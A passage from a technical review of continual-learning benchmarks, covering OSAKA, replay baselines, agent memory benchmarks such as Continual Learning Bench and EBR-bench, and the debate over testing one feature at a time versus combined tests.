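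The paper has no such comparison for the other methods. BGD and online Adam train on all the data they receive, so their scores on one type of task reflect the whole stream. Finding out which feature hurts them would require running the same methods with announced switches, without revisits, or without out-of-distribution tasks. The experimenters varied the switching rate, but they tested only ordinary training and their own method both with and without pre-training. The tables show that the methods' ranking changes with the switching rate and the type of task when all the features are present, but not that it differs from the ranking in single-feature tests.

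The main tables also have no replay baseline. Caccia and colleagues say replay requires a lot of computation, but in Ghunaim and colleagues' test, plain experience replay needed the least and outperformed the other methods. Replay might do badly in OSAKA, because a stored example keeps the label of an old task and can contradict the current one, but this is a guess without an experiment. Caccia and colleagues base their claim that current continual-learning techniques fail in OSAKA on BGD and its two relatives.

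The comparison does not separate the effect of pre-training from the effect of method type, because MAML and ANIL were pre-trained while BGD, MetaBGD and MetaCOG started from random weights. On Synbols at 0.90, pre-training raised Continual-MAML by 12.1 points, so it could account for all of MAML's 9.0-point lead over MetaBGD. It is less likely to explain BGD's 35-point deficit, because ordinary training in that setting did no better with pre-training (26.6% for fine-tuning) than without it (27.5% for online Adam).

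Tuning favoured the paper's own method. Each table row got the same number of random trials, but Continual-MAML has four rows in the Synbols and Tiered-ImageNet tables, so its best version was chosen from about four times as many trials as each baseline. The final runs used 20 new streams, but these were drawn from the same datasets as the tuning streams, so tuning had access to the supposedly unexpected tasks. Cha and Cho's two-phase protocol avoids this problem.

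In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of the OSAKA paper, one reviewer objected more broadly that the test was too specific and designed mainly for methods between meta-learning and continual learning. Because tasks return, the environment itself also provides replay, which makes it hard to tell how much a method forgets. Caccia and colleagues answer that deployed systems benefit from the same implicit replay, that pre-training happens only once, and that OSAKA doesn't strictly require it. The reviewer attributed the remaining disagreement to whether researchers should build for what they expect to matter later or for the limits of current applications. In the meta-review, the area chair called the paper borderline but sided with Caccia and colleagues on realism.

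OSAKA's realism depends on labels arriving right after each prediction, and Caccia and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications they come late. They also give an example of harm that a system could cause despite a good score. A diagnostic system could forget how to diagnose an earlier group of patients while learning about a new one.

### Later results on the same kind of stream

In *Learning where to learn*, von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues (2021), including Caccia, used OSAKA's public code to rerun the Omniglot stream. They added to Continual-MAML a learned on/off mask that determines which weights can change during fast adaptation. The mask raised accuracy from 92.8% to 94.2% at $\alpha = 0.98$ and from 83.3% to 86.3% at $\alpha = 0.90$. They copied the scores of all the older methods from the original paper, so the study does not check the original ranking.

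*Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection* (2023) provides a better check, with new results for several of the methods on Tiered-ImageNet. It tests probabilities of 0.90 and 0.75, and the lower one gives visits of only four steps. The table compares its results with those from 2020. LEEDS is the 2023 paper's own method, and CMAML++ is its version of Continual-MAML.

| Method | 0.98 (2020) | 0.90 (2020) | 0.90 (2023) | 0.75 (2023) |
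|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEEDS | – | – | 66.1 | 64.5 |
| Continual-MAML | 69.1 | 53.4 | 63.8 | 61.3 |
| MAML | 59.3 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| ANIL | 62.4 | 58.1 | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| MetaBGD | 55.9 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 44.6 |
| BGD | 54.8 | 27.7 | 41.0 | 35.5 |
| FOML | – | – | 35.9 | 32.0 |

In both studies, Continual-MAML beats MAML when tasks last longer and loses to it when they change faster, but the ranking changes at different points. At the 0.90 setting, MAML led by 7.0 points in 2020 and trailed by 1.4 in 2023. BGD also scored 13 points higher in the later study at the same nominal setting, so implementation and tuning can change scores by as much as many of the gaps between methods.

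*Fully Online Meta-Learning Without Task Boundaries* (Rajasegaran, Finn and Levine, 2022) proposed FOML for streams in which tasks change gradually. FOML never resets its working weights. It uses a second set of weights, trained on all the data seen so far, to pull the working weights towards solutions that adapt quickly. In the paper's experiments, which included a sequence of 1,200 tasks made from CIFAR-100, FOML learned new tasks faster than the leading online methods, including one that was given the task boundaries. But on the OSAKA-style stream, it scored 26 points below MAML and also scored below BGD.

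The abrupt switches probably explain much of this. Like online Adam, FOML carries one task's weights into the next without a reset, and a visit of ten or four steps leaves little time to recover. However, the comparison comes from a rival method's paper, and FOML may not have been run with its best settings.

Few researchers have adopted the full benchmark. Kowadlo, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding continual few-shot learning benchmarks to include recognition of specific instances*, describe OSAKA and note that most methods do badly on it, but they extend a different benchmark. They complain that many methods have been tested on only one of the competing benchmarks, so their results can't be compared.

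### Replay on a similar stream

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the missing replay baselines in a different field, question answering, in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*. They criticized OSAKA for using simple networks and for drawing each step's data from a single task. They first trained BART, a pre-trained language model, to answer questions from one dataset, then deployed it on a stream of questions from others.

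Each of the 100 steps has 64 questions. Most of the unfamiliar ones come from one main source, which changes at random as in OSAKA, and the rest come from the other sources. The share of questions from the original dataset shrinks over time. The learner trains only on the questions it got wrong.

The score averages four kinds of accuracy at the end of the stream: on the original data, on past questions from the stream, on incoming questions so far, and on held-out questions from the same sources. The table shows the gain in percentage points over a model that never updates. MIR and MaxLoss are replay methods that select the stored examples most at risk of being forgotten.

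| Stream | Naive fine-tuning | EWC | Replay | MaxLoss | MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.8 | 19.5 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Main source changes more often | 23.4 | 24.1 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 26.0 |
| Main source changes less often | 18.6 | 19.4 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| More mixed sources | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| Most mixed sources | 17.4 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

All three replay methods beat naive fine-tuning and EWC in every stream, so the ranking of the method families did not change. The best method changed from MIR to plain replay to MaxLoss, but it never led by more than 1.2 points, and the table doesn't report variation across repeated runs. Lin, Wang and colleagues tuned all the methods on the standard stream only, which may also have changed the ranking on the other streams. Their replay methods could store every past error and the whole original dataset,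 a much larger memory than most continual-learning tests allow.

This doesn't show how replay would perform in OSAKA. Each question here always has the same answer, so stored examples never contradict the current task.

### Recovery without special training

OSAKA rewards quick recovery, and *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (June 2026) shows how much that choice matters for plain training. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 20 tasks made from MNIST and CIFAR-100. They saved the network after each task and tested every saved copy on all past and future tasks, after it adapted to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples.

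With no examples, replay was far ahead on old tasks, and plain gradient descent often did little better than guessing. After five examples, plain gradient descent came close to replay. It improved much more on old tasks than on tasks the network had not yet seen, so the network had kept something from its earlier training. EWC, by contrast, became worse at adapting to future tasks over the course of the longer sequences.

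OSAKA's plain learner, online Adam, did not recover this easily. It scored below 30% on all three streams, even with ten batches per visit at $\alpha = 0.90$. Inamdar and colleagues fully trained their networks on each task before the stream moved on, and they adapted a separate copy for each test. In OSAKA, the learner has one short visit to learn a task, and any changes it makes to adapt carry over into the next visit.

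## Later combined tests and the case for testing one feature at a time

After OSAKA, work on combined testing went into software for comparing settings, into reinforcement learning and, more recently, into agents built on language models.

### Settings arranged by what they assume

Normandin and colleagues built the software framework Sequoia in 2021 on the idea that every continual-learning test is a set of assumptions. A test may assume that tasks have sharp boundaries, that the learner is given a signal at each boundary, and that it is given the task's identity again at the final test. Dropping an assumption gives a more general setting, so the settings can be arranged in a tree, with the most general at the root and each branch adding assumptions.

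The tree determines which methods can run in which settings. A method that needs no task labels can run in a test that supplies them, because it can ignore them. Code written for one setting therefore also works in every more restrictive setting below it. But a method with separate output heads can't run in a class-incremental test, which doesn't supply the task labels needed to choose a head. Sequoia puts supervised learning in the same tree as reinforcement learning, as the special case in which the learner's answers don't affect what it sees next.

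With such a tree, a researcher can start with several general methods, add one assumption at a time and see where their ranking changes. Specialized methods join the comparison once the test supplies the information they need. General methods will probably then drop in rank because they ignore that information, and the size of the drop roughly measures how much the information helps.

### Agents that have to work out the task

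In van de Ven and colleagues' image tests, hiding the task at test time lowered every score, including that of joint training. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022) found a different pattern in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*.

The baseline, 3RL, adds replay and a recurrent network to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Replaying stored experience protects performance on old tasks. The recurrent network carries a summary of recent observations, actions and rewards from step to step, which lets the agent infer which task it is doing. Earlier work had treated two kinds of agent as approximate upper limits: agents told which task they are doing, and agents trained on all the tasks at once. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, 3RL matched both and sometimes beat them.

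An agent sees a sequence of events and can use the first few to identify the task, whereas an image classifier must answer from one picture. A task's name also doesn't show how the task relates to others, for example that opening a drawer resembles opening a door. Caccia and colleagues found evidence that 3RL's advantage came from quickly inferring how a new task relates to earlier ones.

The result depends on the agent being able to tell tasks apart from its observations and rewards. If two tasks produced the same observations and rewards until the agent made a serious mistake, knowing the task's name would help much more. 3RL also stores its past experience, so a tight memory limit might restore the advantage of agents that are told which task they face.

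### Language models that learn by keeping text

The weights of agents built on language models usually stay fixed after release. These agents carry experience forward as text, such as the earlier conversation, their own notes or a database of extracted memories, which the surrounding software (the *harness*) feeds back to the model. Benchmarks for this kind of learning have multiplied. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five, on tasks from software engineering to news forecasting, and adds another, in which an agent carries out a series of machine-learning research projects.

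*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of 12 to 120 related problems with some hidden regularity that the agent can discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar product database with obscure table names, where some product groups list prices in cents and others in dollars. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

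This test combines several difficulties that older benchmarks separate. Its regularities were chosen so that a model can't have learned them in pre-training, and some of them change partway through the sequence. In another task, the agent must map radio transmitters that go silent for long stretches and later return. An agent that reports only the transmitters it can currently hear will miss the silent ones.

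Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its state wiped before every problem. Let $\bar r^{\,sf}$ be the average score with experience, $\bar r^{\,sl}$ the average without it, and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible. The first of their two measures is *gain*, the share of the available room for improvement that experience fills. The second, *reward*, replaces the system's own baseline with a fixed one, the score $r_{\text{ext}}$ of GPT-5.4 without memory:

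$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,sf} - \bar r^{\,sl}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,sl}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{\bar r^{\,sf} - r_{\text{ext}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{ext}}}$$

Gain and reward can rank systems differently, because gain measures how much a system improves and reward measures how well it performs against a fixed baseline. Suppose the maximum score is 100 and the baseline is 40. A system that improves from 30 to 50 has a gain of 20/70, or 29%, and a reward of 10/60, or 17%. One that improves from 60 to 68 has a lower gain, 20%, but a higher reward, 47%.

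The cleanest comparison uses the same model throughout, so the table shows five ways of giving GPT-5.4 a memory. Full context keeps the whole history in the model's input. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. The notepad lets the model take its own notes, and ACE maintains a playbook that it revises after each problem. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, summarizes long conversations. Scores are percentages averaged over the six tasks, and cost is for one run through all of them.

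| Memory for GPT-5.4 | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
| Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.3 |
| Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |

Plain full context had the highest reward. ACE cost more than three times as much and earned less than a quarter of that reward. Full context's lead over Mem0 is less certain, with 95% intervals of ±9.1 points for full context and ±6.4 for Mem0. The two were level on gain, which means Mem0 learned as much from experience but started from a lower baseline.

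The best type of memory also depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, full context scored 18.8 reward points higher than the notepad. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad scored 5.4 points higher, though the intervals overlap. Across all twelve systems, Kendall's tau between the reward and gain rankings was 0.67, and full context with Sonnet 4.6 ranked first on both.

Scores on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, have changed since the paper. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad rose from tenth to sixth, and its reward from 3.5% to 13.2%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 now has a higher gain than full context (22.4% against 18.9%). The listed costs match the paper's, so these are probably the same runs with revised scoring. The top three by reward are unchanged, and the rank correlation (tau) between the old and new reward rankings is 0.82.

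To see where the learning came from, Asawa and colleagues split gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when only older experience can help. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system but adapted less well. Full context and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were the most plastic. GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost no stability.

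The finding that simple context beats dedicated memory applies to a limited range of cases. Dedicated memory is meant for histories too long to fit in the model's context window, and the test sequences are short, as Asawa and colleagues acknowledge. They tested no method that changes the model's weights. The models they tested date from December 2025 to April 2026, and stronger models may make better use of a notepad or a playbook.

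### When a list of tasks can't tell good memory from bad

An easier way to build such a benchmark is to put problems from existing benchmarks in sequence. Asawa and colleagues rejected this because standard benchmark problems are meant to be independent, so experience with one seldom helps with the next.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared controlled streams, in which later tasks reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with naive streams that don't guarantee any reuse. The tasks covered coding, web research and language reasoning. Results on the naive streams differed little between memory designs, while the controlled streams showed more clearly which designs learned better.

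If nothing carries over between tasks, every memory design has a true gain near zero and the gaps between designs are smaller than the noise. By the earlier formula for expected tau, two repetitions of such a test would rank the designs almost independently of each other. A naive list can detect only harm. Shu and colleagues found that on naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse.

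Averaging results over a stream can hide differences between methods, even when the stream is controlled. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing*, a small study from October 2026, compared an agent that stored reusable code with agents that stored only prose. It reports that the code bank's advantage appeared later in the sequence, and recommends comparing memory designs on items that require different amounts of recombination instead of ranking them by one overall score.

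Task order also matters here. *ContinualSkillBench* arranges 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains by increasing difficulty. Working through them in sequence generally helped, but how much it helped varied a lot between models and domains. In the main setting of *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent must pass each level to unlock the next, so results on later levels compare only the agents that reached them.

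### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a narrower test in which agents repeat one unfamiliar activity. The test, EBR-bench, uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. An agent plays the same opening segment repeatedly, can write itself notes, and can achieve up to 21 objectives per game.

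At the launch on July 1, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below an expert human's 20 objectives. Newer models outscored those from the year before only because they started higher.

The agents' two clearest weaknesses were that they lost too many cards and explored little. Players lose cards to enemies and obstacles, and the day ends when the cards run out. Random play lost 3.5 cards per round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, and the expert lost 0.6. Players can build 32 broad types of deck, but each model played its most common type in 50% to 100% of its practice games. Giving the agents an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

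Epoch AI then changed the protocol several times, and its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* records the effect of each change. The score had been the average of the last fifth of the games, but from late July it was the better of the last two, which favours models with more variable scores. If a model's scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, the better of two games will average about 1.1 objectives above its mean, while a model that always scores the same gains nothing.

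The point at which software compresses an agent's growing history into a summary mattered more. Starting this compression at 250,000 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of near the model's limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. The threshold alone therefore moved the two models 25 points, or about 5 objectives, relative to each other. Epoch AI responded at first by reporting each model's better result.

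An outside auditor, Generality Labs, asked what the test measured. Agents could carry lessons between games only through their notes and the compressed summaries, so the auditor suggested switching each of these off to see what it contributed. Epoch AI judged that impractical because models compress their history several times within a single game. It instead compared ten-game runs with two-game runs, in which the agent has no time to practise. The difference is the *learning score*.

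At the time of the audit, learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. The zero scores from the summer already used the new scoring, so the change in scoring can't explain the rise, and better models are the more likely cause.

High scores did not always mean broad skill. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported on October 7 that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card because it lets a player skip much of the tactical play the test is meant to measure. Several other leading models scored about the same without the card.

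After Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named that model, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten games. The July conclusion had held for less than half a year. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI measured human learning as the difference between a player's first two and last two games, because a person's memory can't be reset. It noted that this may overstate human learning, since players knew their first games didn't count. If so, the gap between models and people may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

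### The argument for isolation

EBR-bench showed in July that agents failed to improve, but Epoch AI had to measure tactics, deck choice and the use of advice separately to learn why. This is the main argument for testing one feature at a time. A combined test shows which method did best, but not which of its properties mattered or which part of the test the other methods failed. A memory system could lose on Continual Learning Bench because it retrieves the wrong notes, its notes go stale when the environment changes, or the sequences are too short to need it, and each of these problems requires a different fix.

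Defenders of single-feature tests also object that a combined test is no more neutral than a simple one, since someone has to decide how much of each difficulty to include. In OSAKA, for example, the share of familiar tasks helps determine whether MAML or BGD leads. Asawa and colleagues give their six tasks equal weight, and Claude Code comes third on reward. But it gained more than any full-context system on the sales and database tasks, so a company that mostly queries databases might choose it over the overall winner.

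The best evidence for testing one feature at a time is that researchers used simple streams to discover catastrophic forgetting, the failure of regularization in class-incremental learning, and the stability gap. In those streams, a sudden drop in accuracy could only come from the switch to a new task. If tasks also returned at random and the images changed style, the same drop would have many possible causes.

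Testing one feature at a time still produces new findings in agent research. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* keeps the model and the tasks fixed and enlarges only the set of tools, skills or helper agents the model can use. One of its two modes also carries no experience forward. Agents still lost the ability to do tasks they had solved before, with a worst-case loss of 34.7% on the backward-transfer measure. Neither weights nor memory had changed, so the losses must come from having more options to choose among. A test that also let the agent keep notes would have had trouble showing this cause.

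### What combined tests can offer in reply

The objection that mixtures are arbitrary also applies to single-feature tests. Split CIFAR-100 gives returning classes a weight of zero, which is as much a choice as OSAKA's 50% and harder to defend for most applications. Some features are also hard to isolate. Korte and colleagues argue that nobody can cleanly vary task order and task similarity independently, because reordering the tasks changes which ones are adjacent. They cite earlier work in which the preceding tasks determined whether high similarity led to more forgetting or less.

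*Factorial designs*, which vary several features at once and test their combinations, give a stronger answer to the objection about causes. *SCLATE* (2026) crossed ten combinations of harness and memory with ten models. Every memory set-up beat the same harness without memory, for every model. No single memory system was best for all models, and adding one to a harness that already had its own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. Eight of those cases involved Hermes, a harness with strong built-in notes and skills. A leaderboard that tested each memory system with only one model could not have separated these effects.

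Cost limits such designs. One run of all twelve systems in Continual Learning Bench costs about $327. Five runs of each of the 32 combinations of five on/off features would cost about $52,000, not counting the runs without memory. The 16-condition design mentioned earlier would cost half as much.

*Ablation*, which starts from the full combination and removes one feature at a time, needs fewer runs than testing every combination. For five features it takes six conditions, as many as the usual design of a base case plus each feature alone. In the earlier invented example, hiding the task switches cut the lead of separate heads over replay by 3 points when no tasks returned and by 8 when they did. Adding hidden switches to the base case would measure the 3-point effect, while removing them from the full combination would measure the 8-point effect, which is the relevant one for a system that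 will face both features. Running both sets takes 12 conditions, so four methods and five seeds require 240 training runs instead of 640. If a feature's effect differs between the two sets, it interacts with at least one other feature, but identifying which would take further runs.

Mundt, Lang and colleagues take a different approach with the CLEVA-Compass, a chart for comparing what studies assumed and measured. The inner part shows the conditions a method assumes, such as learning online or without task labels. The outer ring shows what the researchers reported, such as forgetting, memory use and computation. Methods from two papers with very different charts shouldn't be ranked together. Readers can see the mismatch in the charts, but they still can't tell which method would do better under matching conditions.

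A benchmark can also combine features to match a specific application. In *Continual Learning: Applications and the Road Forward* (2023), Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues surveyed recent conference papers and found that most limited how much old data a learner may store. They compared this restriction with the needs of five practical problems, including editing facts in a model, learning on small devices and retraining large models more efficiently. A company that retrains its own model usually still has its old data, and computation is the scarcer resource. A test for that case should limit computation. In experiments by Ghunaim and colleagues, doing so was enough for plain replay to outperform more elaborate methods.

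In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to the tasks themselves. They discuss cases such as robots whose movements must stay within physical limits, and tasks that vary continuously instead of coming in separate units. Existing methods often fail in these cases, partly because their designers assumed a growing list of classes. On this view, a test that combined the five usual features but used only image classes would still leave out much of the difficulty.

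Among the agent benchmarks, Continual Learning Bench comes closest to an application-based test. Two or three specialists in each field reviewed every task for realism, knowledge that carries over between problems and a measurable chance to improve, spending about two hours each per round of review. The last two criteria exclude jobs in which past experience is useless or misleading, although real agents will meet such jobs. Remembering everything therefore does a system less harm on these tasks than it would in ordinary work, and the results of Shu and colleagues on naive streams suggest that this harm can outweigh the benefit.
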